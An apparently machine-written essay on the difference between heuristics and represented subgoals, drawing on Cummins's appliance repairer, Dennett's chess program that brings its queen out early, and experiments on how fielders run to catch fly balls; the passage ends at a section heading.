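# Heuristics and Represented Subgoals in Human and Artificial Decision-Making

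## Heuristics, goals and subgoals

People, animals and machines do many things that make sense only because of what comes afterwards. Somebody walks to a bus stop, for example, only because a bus leaves from there for the office. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists explain such behaviour in two ways. The agent (whoever or whatever acts) may hold a subgoal, an intermediate state that it works towards because it expects that state to lead to something it wants. Or it may follow a heuristic, a simple rule that produces the useful act without the agent working out the consequences. The two can look identical from outside until circumstances change. The difference matters to anyone who has to predict what an agent will do, and lately to engineers who want to find out what an artificial agent is working towards.

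In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) compared two ways of repairing an appliance. A novice starts with the goal of starting a dead toaster and the belief that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in. From these the novice derives the need to find out whether the toaster is plugged in. The expert skips the derivation and follows a rule: if it doesn't start, check the plug. Cummins had in mind an imaginary expert system called FIXIT. Expert systems are programs meant to match a human specialist in a narrow field, and they consist of if-then rules. Whenever the contents of working memory match the "if" part of a rule, the program carries out the "then" part.

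The novice's derivation takes more work than it seems to. A toaster that won't start may have a broken element, so the novice has to reason from the failure back to several possible causes and decide to check the plug first. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning, from a goal to a step that would help achieve it, means-ends analysis. Herbert Simon (1992), an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, traced it to work by Otto Selz in 1913 and Karl Duncker in 1945. He regarded if-then rules like the expert's as descendants of the stimulus-response links of behaviourism.

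If the appliance is a cordless drill, the expert following the rule will still look for a plug until somebody amends the rule. The novice, on learning that the drill runs on a battery, gives up the belief about plugs for this case and drops the subgoal that depended on it. A novice who also knows that a flat battery stops a drill will derive a new subgoal without further instruction. The belief about plugs is useful for other goals too. Someone who wants a food processor to stay off while they clean the blades can infer from it that they should pull the plug, but the rule for appliances that won't start doesn't help there. Real repairers mostly have both the rule and the belief, which the example separates to show how they differ.

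The two also differ in when they stop checking the plug. Cummins pointed out in a note that the bare rule would keep matching as long as the appliance stayed dead, so the programmer would have to add a record that the plug had been checked. The novice needs no such addition, because once the novice finds that the plug is in, the belief gives no further reason to check it.

The expert is faster. The novice has to remember the belief at the right moment and then reason from it, and may forget about plugs altogether or reason well from a false belief. The expert's typical mistake is to apply the rule where it does no good. Cummins argued for these differences from the structure of the case, without measurements, but some measurements exist. Kieras and Bovair, in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, had people work out the operating procedures of an unfamiliar device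 while thinking aloud. Those who knew how the device worked inferred the procedures in almost the minimum time. A second group, without that knowledge, found similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with much more effort. Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then predicted the delay between control actions from the amount of inference each step required, and the response times supported the predictions. Neither group in the first study had a ready-made rule, so its result concerns the advantage of reasoning over blind search. The second study supports the claim that the expert is faster, but only indirectly, through its finding that each inference takes time.

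Cummins rejected what he described as the received view, that novice and expert know the same thing and merely store it in different forms. Someone who has the rule knows what to do, perhaps without knowing why, while someone who has the belief knows a fact about appliances and must still work out what to do. The food processor example supports him, because the rule and the belief would be equally useful there if they were the same knowledge.

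### The terms

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. Yudkowsky (2001) called this a "supergoal" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early attempt to design the goals of a benevolent artificial intelligence. Other writers call it a "terminal goal". A subgoal is a state worth bringing about only because it is likely to lead to a further goal. Subgoals form chains. For example, a person opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do their job, and does their job to make money.

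Each event in such a chain derives value from the outcome it leads to. In Yudkowsky's example, an outcome A is worth 14.81 more to the agent than its absence. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A therefore has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If a change elsewhere in the agent's goals reduces A's value to 10.06, E's value falls to 8.35, although E itself has not changed.

"Heuristic" can mean a rule of action, such as the expert's rule, but in computer science it often means an estimate of how far one still is from a goal. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, evaluated positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features, because even a very fast machine cannot follow every line of play to a known win or loss. Pieces matter in chess only as a means of winning, so the count served as a proxy for the prospect of a win. Such an estimate ranks situations, but the agent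 still has to look for moves that lead to the better ones.

Representation is the hardest of these terms to define. Cummins distinguished a rule that a system stores in memory and can consult from a rule that it merely executes. Even a rubber band executes a rule, to stretch when pulled. He counted a state as knowledge or belief only if it was available as a premise in reasoning and could be assessed against evidence. The matching requirement for a goal is that the state should guide the choice of actions. So an agent represents something when it contains a state that stands for that thing and uses the state in its reasoning or control. Systems can also carry information without an internal symbol for it, which Cummins called inexplicit information, as a chess program may when it habitually brings its queen out early.

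An agent can represent a rule without representing its purpose. Someone who has memorized "check the plug" from a manual can recite it, yet may not mentally connect the plug with getting the toaster to start.

### Why limited agents need subgoals

The standard theory of rational choice manages without subgoals altogether. It ranks every available action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

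Here *s* is a possible final outcome, U(*s*) is its value to the agent, and P(*s* | *a*) is its probability if the agent takes action *a*. The formula multiplies value by probability for each outcome and adds up the results (Σ). The agent picks the action with the highest total.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* applies the formula to the choice of whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. Her probability of survival is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of giving the drug is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. The calculation assigns no utility to the injection or to the infection clearing up, because the probabilities already account for whatever happens between the action and the outcome. The same is true of longer plans, since a whole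 sequence of acts can count as one action.

Subgoals reappear when an agent has to compute the probabilities. If a state B tends to lead to C no matter how the planner reaches B, a planner who wants C can save effort by first finding a B that leads to C and then an action that leads to B. The essay therefore treats instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means, as "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans". Yudkowsky had already described subgoals in 2001 as stored intermediate results that an agent with enough computing power could in principle do without.

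The formula need not describe a thought process either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out conditions under which an agent's preferences fit such a sum. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects, its preferences must not form a cycle, and it must meet two more technical conditions on how it treats mixtures of prospects. The theorem concerns the pattern of the preferences and does not specify what produces them.

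The formula is unworkable as a procedure for all but small problems. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed out that it requires the agent to attach a definite pay-off to each possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know how probable each one is under each action, and that it leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. He saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed studying behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have, and later called this bounded rationality.

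Simon used chess to compare exhaustive search with selective search. In the middle game, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon searched two middle-game positions the way he thought players do. He looked for positions that are clearly won, picked a move that might lead to one, and checked the opponent's replies. He needed fewer than 100 variations for each position. The trial was rough, and the method works only where clearly won positions make up a good share of those that are in fact won. But the saving was about 22 orders of magnitude, so it would still be large even if his counts were far too low.

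Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates the same point with simpler arithmetic, using a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Blind search would take fifty billion billion trials on average, half of the 100¹⁰ possible combinations. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 trials. Each dial set correctly is a subgoal, and the click is a heuristic in the sense that it gives an estimate of progress. The number of trials falls so far because setting one dial doesn't disturb the others. Subgoals in ordinary life do interfere with each other, but Yudkowsky held that keeping track of the interference still takes less work than considering every combination of actions separately.

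Thinking also takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost, but suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, though he could not prove it. *Inquiry under bounds*, a series on a philosophy blog, defends the view that in many circumstances, though not all, rationality requires limited agents to decide by quick and frugal heuristics. If that is right, the expert who checks the plug without thinking has no fault to correct.

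### What is in the agent, and what justifies the behaviour

The repairer example raises two easily confused questions, a descriptive one about what the agent contains and how it produces the behaviour, and a normative one about what makes the behaviour sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a third, prescriptive question about which procedure suits an agent with given limits, and illustrates it with arithmetic. The same axioms set the standard for children and adults, but a good curriculum for children differs from one for adults, and neither consists of reciting the axioms. Similarly, a rule such as the expert's can be good advice under a standard that does not mention the rule.

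Yudkowsky wrote that human heuristics may not take the form of subgoals in the mind, even where one would have to regard them as subgoals normatively. A behaviour is a "subgoal in the normative sense" if its whole justification is its contribution to a further goal, whether or not the agent represents that contribution. Whether a behaviour is represented as a subgoal and whether it is one normatively are therefore separate questions, and their answers can combine in four ways.

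| | Justified only as a means | Not justified as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Represented as a goal** | A novice works out that the plug needs checking | A woman wants her sister to recover, for the sister's own sake |
| **Not represented as a goal** | An expert checks the plug by rule | A rubber band stretches when pulled |

The right-hand column includes both the sister's recovery, which needs no further justification, and the stretching of a rubber band, which has a cause but no justification. Behaviour can also move from one row to another. Yudkowsky observed that getting into the car to go to work is probably a reflex for most people, who start to think of it as a subgoal only when something goes wrong. Someone who has lost the car keys, for example, may then take the train instead.

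A provisional test is that a behaviour is a subgoal in the normative sense if it would be right to drop it once it stopped serving the further goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a person who pockets the car keys to drive out for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's stock. The person takes the keys back out because they no longer need to drive there. Similarly, someone who needs to get into a car to go to the supermarket would not rip the door off with a steam shovel, because getting in that way would no longer help them get there.

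The test concerns what it would be right for an agent to do, which the agent may fail to do. An expert who keeps looking for the plug of a cordless drill has not thereby acquired a final goal of finding plugs. The persistence is evidence about what the expert represents, but it does not change the justification for the rule.

Giving up a goal counts for the test only when the goal has stopped being useful for a further goal, not when something else outweighs it. People will give up even final goals if the consequences are bad enough. In the essay's example, a brother would withhold penicillin from his sister if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Unlike the car keys, her life has not lost its value to him, but the destruction of the Earth outweighs it.

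It is harder to tell when a behaviour has stopped serving its goal. In the keys example, one trip is enough to find out. But some rules have only nonlocal support, which means the justification applies to following the rule over many occasions, not to each occasion separately. One wasted effort is therefore no reason to drop such a rule.

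## A chess program that brings its queen out early

An expert system like FIXIT contains a line about the plug that anyone reading through it can find, but other habits are not written down this way. The designer of a chess-playing program once complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting the rival's play, because one could usually chase that queen around the board. The queen is the most powerful piece and too valuable to exchange for a lesser one, so it generally has to retreat when a lesser piece attacks it, and the attacker gains time. Yet the rival program had many levels of explicit representation, and none of them contained anything like the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

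Dennett (1977), in *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought* (reprinted in his book *Brainstorms*), used the story against the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that representations of the rules organisms follow help to cause their behaviour, and that this distinguishes organisms from other things. Dennett also gave the example of people's belief that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. Most people have believed this for years, although the thought had never occurred to them, and they are unlikely to have worked it out and stored it in childhood. Dennett concluded that beliefs need not match representations in the head one for one, and that the designer's remark was true of the program as a whole without being written in any part of it.

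### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had already described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. The design stance means following the program's instructions and assuming that every part works. The physical stance means tracing electrical energy through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, except for breakdowns such as a missing power supply. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still take the intentional stance, which means crediting the computer with certain information and with goals such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence, working out the most rational move given that information and those goals, and expecting the computer to make it.

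Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, as beliefs and desires are. Dennett claimed only that people can explain and predict the computer's play by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. He saw the choice of stance as practical. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

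The early queen move is an awkward case for this method, which begins by assuming that the machine is well designed, because a well-designed program would not make it. Dennett allowed for flaws, however. In his account, people start with a high opinion of a player's rationality and lower it as mistakes appear, but they revise the information or goals they have ascribed before they give up on rationality altogether. The designer makes this kind of revision by ascribing to the program a false belief about openings, which makes the move reasonable. A misplaced desire to have the queen out would also make it reasonable, and the program's moves alone may not show which of the two to ascribe.

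Dennett also limited the purpose of such ascriptions to predicting actions. He imagined a robot, Ruth, that models a woman called Mary process by process, and a second robot, Sally, that runs an equivalent program but computes differently. Ascribing one of Mary's beliefs to all three predicts their actions equally well, but it does not predict their delays and slips. Cummins did want to explain differences in delays and slips between the novice repairer and the expert. The novice and the expert also act differently when they meet a cordless drill, whereas two equivalent programs could not act differently.

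### Four ways to get the queen out

Cummins began *Inexplicit Information* with Dennett's anecdote. He agreed that people usefully describe systems in terms of contents that the systems do not represent anywhere, but he complained that Dennett did not ask how such descriptions relate to what the machine does represent. Cummins looked for the machine's representations in what it constructs and stores while it runs, rather than in the text of its program. He called the machine CHESS.

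The program might, for instance, include a rule to form the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece whenever some circumstance C arises. The rule mentions neither queens nor openings. But if C regularly arises early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, CHESS will regularly form the goal of deploying the queen. Cummins thought programmers write such rules by accident all too easily, and that Dennett's actual case was quite likely one of them. He set it aside as boring because CHESS then has an ordinary explicit goal. The case matters more to someone inspecting a machine, who could find this goal by looking at working memory during play but not by searching the program text.

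Cummins then assumed that CHESS never forms any representation with that content, and described three other ways in which the information could be there.

The cause of the early queen moves may lie in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. It can then rely on the power supply being in order without storing that as a fact. Suppose, similarly, that CHESS examines moves by its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to higher-rated pieces only if it finds nothing acceptable. The programmer expects this to hold the queen back, but designed the scoring of moves mainly for the middle game and endgame and gave a lot of weight to aggressiveness. Few opening moves are aggressive, so few score well, and the search order meant to hold the queen back soon leads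 CHESS to move it. CHESS has in effect assumed that every other move is too tame.

The information may also lie partly in the environment. Cummins compared this with directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of crossings and houses. They lead to the house without stating where it is. Somebody with one set of directions to Cummins's house and another to Paul's could not tell whether the two men live in the same place without following both sets on the ground or on a detailed map. CHESS might likewise use a set of poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, none of them concerned with the queen. Strong opponents exploit these tactics to create positions in which only the queen can protect CHESS's knights. They tend to respond to CHESS in similar ways, so the queen comes out early in game after game, although neither the programmer nor CHESS thinks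 that it should. Cummins wrote that if anybody has the goal of bringing the queen out early, it is the opponent.

Finally, the program may contain a plain instruction to bring out the queen if it is early in the game. The designer's remark seems to fit this case best, but Cummins denied that CHESS has such a belief even here.

### Representing a rule and executing it

His reason was that CHESS executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band executes its rule. CHESS does represent the position on the board, in a stored record that another instruction makes it update after each of the opponent's moves. That record comes close to being a belief by Cummins's two conditions, because CHESS can use it as a premise, for example to infer that a bishop is under attack, and can check it against evidence if CHESS can learn. A belief about the queen would have to work in the same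 way. With such a belief, CHESS might reject a pawn move because it shuts in a queen that ought to come out, or begin to doubt the rule after losing enough games by it. The instruction alone makes neither possible, since it gives CHESS only a disposition to move the queen.

Cummins argued that storing the program on a computer does not mean CHESS represents the rule, because the stored file is data for the interpreter, a separate program that reads the instructions and carries them out. CHESS itself has no access to the file. If an engineer built the same instructions into the hardware, CHESS would play as before without any stored copy. Putting the rule into CHESS's memory would not by itself change any of its moves, because something would still have to pass control to the rule.

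Cummins reserved the term "procedural knowledge", or know-how, for rules that a system holds in memory. Others would say that CHESS has such knowledge simply because it executes the rule, but Cummins observed that nobody says rubber bands know how to stretch.

The four mechanisms could produce the same opening moves, but they call for different repairs.

| How the queen comes out | What CHESS represents | What would keep the queen at home |
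|---|---|---|
| CHESS forms a goal during play | The position and the goal of deploying the queen | Rating another piece above the queen |
| The flow of control reaches the queen too soon | The position and the scores of moves | Giving aggressiveness less weight in the opening |
| Opponents draw the queen out | The position | Opponents who leave the knights alone |
| CHESS executes an instruction | The position and the stage of the game | Deleting the instruction |

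### Whose goal it is

CHESS has the goal in the first row of the table. In the two middle rows, neither CHESS nor its programmer has it. In the last row, the programmer thought the queen should come out early, and CHESS just brings it out. The designer's remark fits all four rows equally well, so it is convenient for an opponent at the board, who can ignore the mechanism, but not much help to anyone who has to repair the program or predict its play against unfamiliar opponents.

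In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) argued that the program does tacitly want its queen out. On Chandler's definition, a system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing that outcome about, and no internal state has the job of triggering the trait for that purpose. In this sense, a fungus that strangles roundworms with a loop wants to kill them. The definition fits the plain instruction, which a programmer wrote to get the queen out. But Chandler applied it to the flow-of-control case, assuming that the programmer had designed CHESS to deploy its queen early, whereas Cummins had described a programmer who put the pieces in an order meant to prevent this. Early deployment is then a side effect rather than a function, so by Chandler's definition CHESS does not tacitly desire it.

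Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, which allows talk of beliefs and desires only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This would exclude thermostats. CHESS would pass if it opened a second path for the queen whenever an opponent closed the first, and moved quite different pieces out of the way to do so, because the goal of bringing the queen out early would connect those moves. But if the queen comes out every time because a knight needs protection, CHESS fails, since the threat to the knight already explains every case.

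Allen Newell, a computer scientist and collaborator of Simon's, took ascription further than Dennett. Computer engineers describe the same machine at several levels, from electrical circuits up to the program and its symbols. Newell's paper *The Knowledge Level* (1981) proposed another level above the program. An agent at this level has a body, knowledge, goals and possible actions, and it obeys a single law: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Its knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to it so that its behaviour follows from the law. The observer doesn't need to know about the agent's internal symbols, and no particular symbol has to correspond to a piece of knowledge or a goal. Stored structures and the processes that use them jointly realize the agent's knowledge and goals.

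Newell said that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems. Unlike Dennett, he held that the levels really exist and are not just an observer's point of view, so a claim about the knowledge level is a scientific hypothesis that may be wrong. He gave the example of a programmer who explains that a chess program can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repeated positions. The programmer means that no amount of processing with the program's current processes and data would select the saving move.

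The designer's remark about CHESS is hard to reconcile with this standard. An agent at the knowledge level knows everything that follows from what it has stored. If CHESS stores the rules of chess and the position, it counts as knowing the dangers of an early queen move, and if its goal is to win, it should avoid the move when those dangers are real. An observer can explain the move by ascribing a second goal, that of having the queen out, or accept that it has no explanation at this level. Newell expected many such failures and called the knowledge level radically incomplete, because whole ranges of behaviour can be described only in terms of the program. He also noted that errors at one level cause behaviour that cannot be explained at the level above. A badly weighted scoring routine is one such error.

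Fodor would have rejected the ascription for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued in 1975 that the best psychological models treat decision-making as a computation, in which an agent represents the consequences of possible actions and evaluates them by its preferences. Computation requires representations to work on, hence his slogan "no computation without representation". Chandler reports that Fodor later accepted that people may ascribe beliefs that correspond to no internal representation, but held that such ascriptions explain nothing. They are derivative, like calling an impure liquid water because of the H₂O in it. Fodor therefore treated the queen rule as procedural knowledge, not as something the program thinks.

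Dennett posed a dilemma for Fodor. If believing something requires a representation in the head, people have no belief about whether zebras wear overcoats until somebody raises the question. If it is enough that they would produce the representation when asked, then belief is partly a matter of dispositions, which Fodor had ruled out. The dilemma is weaker for the queen than for the zebras, because no prompt could make CHESS produce the thought that it should bring its queen out early.

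Cummins's position is the most defensible here. He agreed with Fodor that CHESS does not believe the rule, but he thought the rule could still help explain its moves. The instructions a system executes are the basic explanation of its behavior, because without them its stored representations would never lead to a move. So information in the program can explain CHESS's early queen moves even if CHESS does not have the goal of getting its queen out early.

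### A tendency that nothing justifies

Bringing a piece out has value in chess only as a means to winning, so early queen play would be a subgoal in the normative sense if anything justified it. But CHESS's habit is a poor means, and it lacks even the nonlocal support that the expert repairer's rule has, because competent opponents exploit it game after game. It might help only against beginners, who sometimes fall for a four-move checkmate with the queen.

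Like the stretching of the rubber band, the habit is therefore neither represented as a goal nor justified as a means. A programmer who wrote the instruction deliberately intended it as a means to winning, which explains why the instruction is there but doesn't make early queen play any better. In the flow-of-control case, the programmer had no such intention, and an observer who inferred from the regular queen moves that somebody wanted them would conclude the opposite of what the programmer intended.

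## A fielder running to catch a ball

Unlike the chess program's early queen moves, a fielder's run to catch a high ball in cricket or baseball is plainly justified, but it is less clear what the fielder represents. The obvious account is that fielders work out where the ball will land and go there. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* traces this view to Saxberg, who suggested that outfielders perceive the ball's initial speed, direction and angle and use them to simulate its flight internally, so that they can run to the predicted spot and wait.

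Fielders have very little information for predicting where a ball will land. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, compared three balls launched at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. The slowest lands 5 metres in front of the fielder, the next at their feet, and the fastest 5 metres behind. After 840 milliseconds the three paths have barely separated, yet most competent fielders would already be running the right way.

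### The angle of gaze

In *Catching a Baseball* (1968), Chapman pointed out that a fielder can get this information from the angle at which they look up at the ball. Suppose that air resistance is negligible, and that the ball leaves eye height at time 0 and returns to it at time T. To stay up that long it must start with an upward speed of gT/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its height above eye level at time t is therefore

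y = (gT/2)t − (g/2)t² = (g/2)t(T − t)

If its horizontal speed is v, its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). A fielder standing at the landing point sees the ball at an angle α above the horizontal, and the tangent of α is height divided by distance:

tan α = (g/2)t(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v)

The remaining time T − t cancels out, so tan α rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives. From anywhere else along the line of flight, it doesn't. For a ball that travels 45 metres in 3 seconds, three fielders who stand still would see these values of tan α:

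| Time since the hit | Fielder at the landing point | Fielder 5 m too deep | Fielder 5 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 2 s | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 s | 0.82 | 0.49 | 2.45 |

If the fielder is too deep, tan α rises more and more slowly and then falls back to zero as the ball drops in front. If the fielder is too close, it rises faster and faster until the ball passes overhead. The fielder can therefore run back when the rise in tan α is speeding up and run in when it is slowing down. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. A fielder can follow it without knowing the ball's speed, its distance or the time left.

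Running also changes the angle, but Chapman showed that a fielder who starts a distance d too deep and runs in at the constant speed d/T to meet the ball still sees tan α rise at a constant rate. The horizontal distance between fielder and ball is then (v + d/T)(T − t), so tan α equals gt/[2(v + d/T)].

McLeod and Dienes accepted the geometry but denied that it solved the fielder's problem, because a fielder would already have to know where and when the ball will land to choose the one correct constant speed. Air resistance also keeps real balls from flying in parabolas. They cited Brancazio's estimate that it can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent.

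Their own explanation works even if the ball's path is not a parabola and the fielder's speed varies. If the fielder keeps tan α rising at any steady rate, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down to eye level. The ball's height above the eyes is then zero, so its horizontal distance from the fielder must also be zero, because otherwise tan α would be zero. Dienes and McLeod (1993), in *How to Catch a Cricket Ball*, had shown that the rule generally works whatever the air resistance, if the fielder can run fast enough.

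### How fielders actually run

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a professional-level cricketer. A bowling machine fired about 50 balls at each of them from 45 metres away, and the balls landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind where the fielder started. The fielders waited about half a second, accelerated until tan α was rising steadily, and then adjusted their speed to keep it rising steadily. In a sample of 42 successful catches, only three showed a statistically reliable departure from a steady rise.

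The fielders were also still running when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. In a second experiment, the machine fired some balls at 64 degrees instead of 45, which kept them in the air for about four seconds instead of three. Fielders with 8 to 10 metres to cover ran more slowly for these balls and again arrived at the same time as the ball, although they could have used the extra second to get to the landing point early.

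This counts against the idea that fielders run to a predicted point and wait there. But McLeod and Dienes conceded that they had not directly tested what the fielders knew. A fielder might know where the ball will land but not use that knowledge while running.

The rule is not enough for balls hit to one side because, as McLeod, Reed and Dienes noted, it sets a running speed but not a path. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, proposed a different rule that covers both. They argued that people are poor at judging acceleration, and that fielders instead run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line. The tangents of its vertical and horizontal angles then grow in a fixed proportion. The Spokesman-Review reported that the researchers videotaped college students catching fly balls and found that they ran along slightly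 curved paths. A fielder who knew the landing point could have run straight to it, although one whose estimate kept changing might also run in a curve.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995), the researchers thought their rule also explained why outfielders crash into walls. A fielder who had calculated that the ball would land beyond the wall would have no reason to run into it. But collisions are weak evidence, because anyone running while looking up may hit a wall.

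All these theories predict that fielders catch ordinary fly balls by running along similar paths. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, therefore used flights that could not occur in nature. According to Brown University (2010), where the experiment took place, eight baseball and four softball players from university teams wore head-mounted displays and ran after virtual balls in a space 40 feet square. The experimenters changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. A player who had predicted the landing point from the early part of the flight should have kept running towards it. Instead, the players adjusted their running as the rule about tan α requires, and Fink and colleagues concluded that the results contradicted both prediction and the straight-line rule. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), from McBeath's own group, later accepted part of this, writing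 that fielders cancel optical acceleration even in virtual reality and when chasing oddly curving pop-ups.

Pop-ups, balls hit almost straight up, also provide evidence from ordinary play. Spin can make them loop near the top of their flight and then speed up horizontally on the way down. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) argues that such paths mislead fielders who rely on optical cues, which would explain why even professionals waver under a seemingly easy ball. Like the repairer who looks for the plug on a cordless drill, these fielders follow a good rule in a case it does not fit.

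### The case for prediction

Some fielders do seem to know where the ball is going. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a deep fly ball, ran to the centre-field fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports that Chodosh and colleagues took Mays as typical of real fielders. In their view, fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. The fielders McLeod and Dienes filmed did not behave like this. But a fielder whose back is turned has no visual angle to control, so the optical rule cannot fully explain that part of the run.

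Fielders must also decide whether a ball is worth chasing. The rule about tan α does not cover this decision, because it applies only if the fielder can run fast enough. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not base this judgment on optical acceleration.

The strongest recent evidence comes from Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*. They proposed that fielders continually re-estimate the landing point from what they see, together with two known constants, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity. If a ball of diameter s looks θ wide, its distance is s/θ. Multiplying that distance by ω, the rate at which the angle of gaze first rises, gives the ball's upward speed, and from this follows the time it will spend in the air:

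T = 2sω/(gθ)

The ball's sideways speed multiplied by T then gives the sideways distance to the landing point, and a similar calculation gives the depth. The fielder runs at the average speed needed to get there in the remaining time.

An estimate that depends on g can be wrong if gravity changes. Aguado and López-Moliner had 12 people (one later excluded) run after virtual footballs under normal gravity and under gravity 10 per cent weaker or stronger. Stronger gravity turned their paths further away from the ball. The predictive model reproduced this shift if it gave the Earth's gravity a weight of 19 per cent and the simulated gravity 81 per cent. A simulated fielder that followed optical rules did not, even with extra adjustable parameters.

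Aguado and López-Moliner argued that Fink's results do not contradict theirs, because the two models are almost indistinguishable under normal gravity. This argument is more convincing for ordinary fly balls than for Fink's altered ones, which no constant gravity would have produced. Aguado and López-Moliner's task may also have encouraged prediction. They told participants to head for the place where they thought the ball would land, hid the ball for the last tenth of its flight, and gave no feedback on success. All the balls landed only 3 metres from the starting position. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge of gravity can affect how people run, but weaker evidence that fielders in a match normally run towards a predicted point.

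### When the rule is the best policy

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used the outfielder to argue that people often do well by ignoring information. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the argument he made with Henry Brighton that air resistance, wind and spin make a ball's flight too complex to model precisely, so people rely on a few robust features and a collection of simple rules, their "adaptive toolbox". In *Gut Feelings* (2007), Gigerenzer put the rule more simply than Chapman had: the fielder looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant.

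This version works badly if taken literally. As McLeod and Dienes had already explained, a fielder who needs to run in would start by backing away, because the angle increases while the ball is rising. A fielder who needs to run back would run too far and have to come back in. Gigerenzer's general argument still holds after this correction, since the rule about tan α does not include wind or spin either.

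Belousov and colleagues asked what the best possible catcher would do. They simulated an agent that sees the ball imprecisely, and less precisely the further the ball is from the centre of its gaze. The agent reacts after a delay and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. It plans the rest of its run to minimize the sum of four quantities: its expected final distance from the ball, its uncertainty at the end, its uncertainty along the way, and the energy it uses. After each step, it looks again and replans.

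When the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the agent started about 6 metres from the landing point, the best plan was to watch the ball throughout. The tangent of the gaze angle rose steadily, as Chapman's rule requires, and the run also fitted the straight-line rule and two related ones. Nobody had programmed any of these rules into the agent. When the ball was going too far overhead for the agent to reach it by running backwards, the best plan was to turn away, sprint, and look for the ball again later. None of the four rules fitted this run, even near the end, when the agent was watching the ball again.

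Belousov and colleagues then varied two ratios. One compared the randomness of the ball's flight with the imprecision of the agent's vision, and the other compared its reaction time with the duration of the flight. For a ball that the agent could not reach by running backwards or sideways alone, the best policy changed as follows:

| | Reaction time short compared with the flight | Reaction time long compared with the flight |
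|---|---|---|
| **Flight predictable** | Turn towards the ball early and watch it to the end | Run to the predicted point without watching |
| **Flight unpredictable** | Alternate between watching and sprinting | No policy reaches the ball |

From a more favourable starting position, the best response to an unpredictable flight was to keep watching and reacting, because a long-range prediction is then little better than a guess. An outfielder has about 3 seconds, so a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds hardly matters. The catcher behind the batter often has only a fraction of a second and may have to rely on prediction. The best strategy also depends on the pursuer's priorities. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives a range of optimal policies, from heading straight for the target's predicted position to chasing its current one, and finds that a penalty for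 being far from the target along the way favours chasing.

Belousov's result supports Gigerenzer's view that the rule is a good one, but it also shows that people cannot infer from a steady rise in tan α alone that a fielder has no estimate of the landing point. The simulated agent represents the ball's expected final position and uses it in every plan, yet under favourable conditions it runs just as the optical rules predict. Fink's altered flights are better evidence against such an estimate, though they mainly count against one that the fielder makes early and does not revise.

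### The landing point as a subgoal

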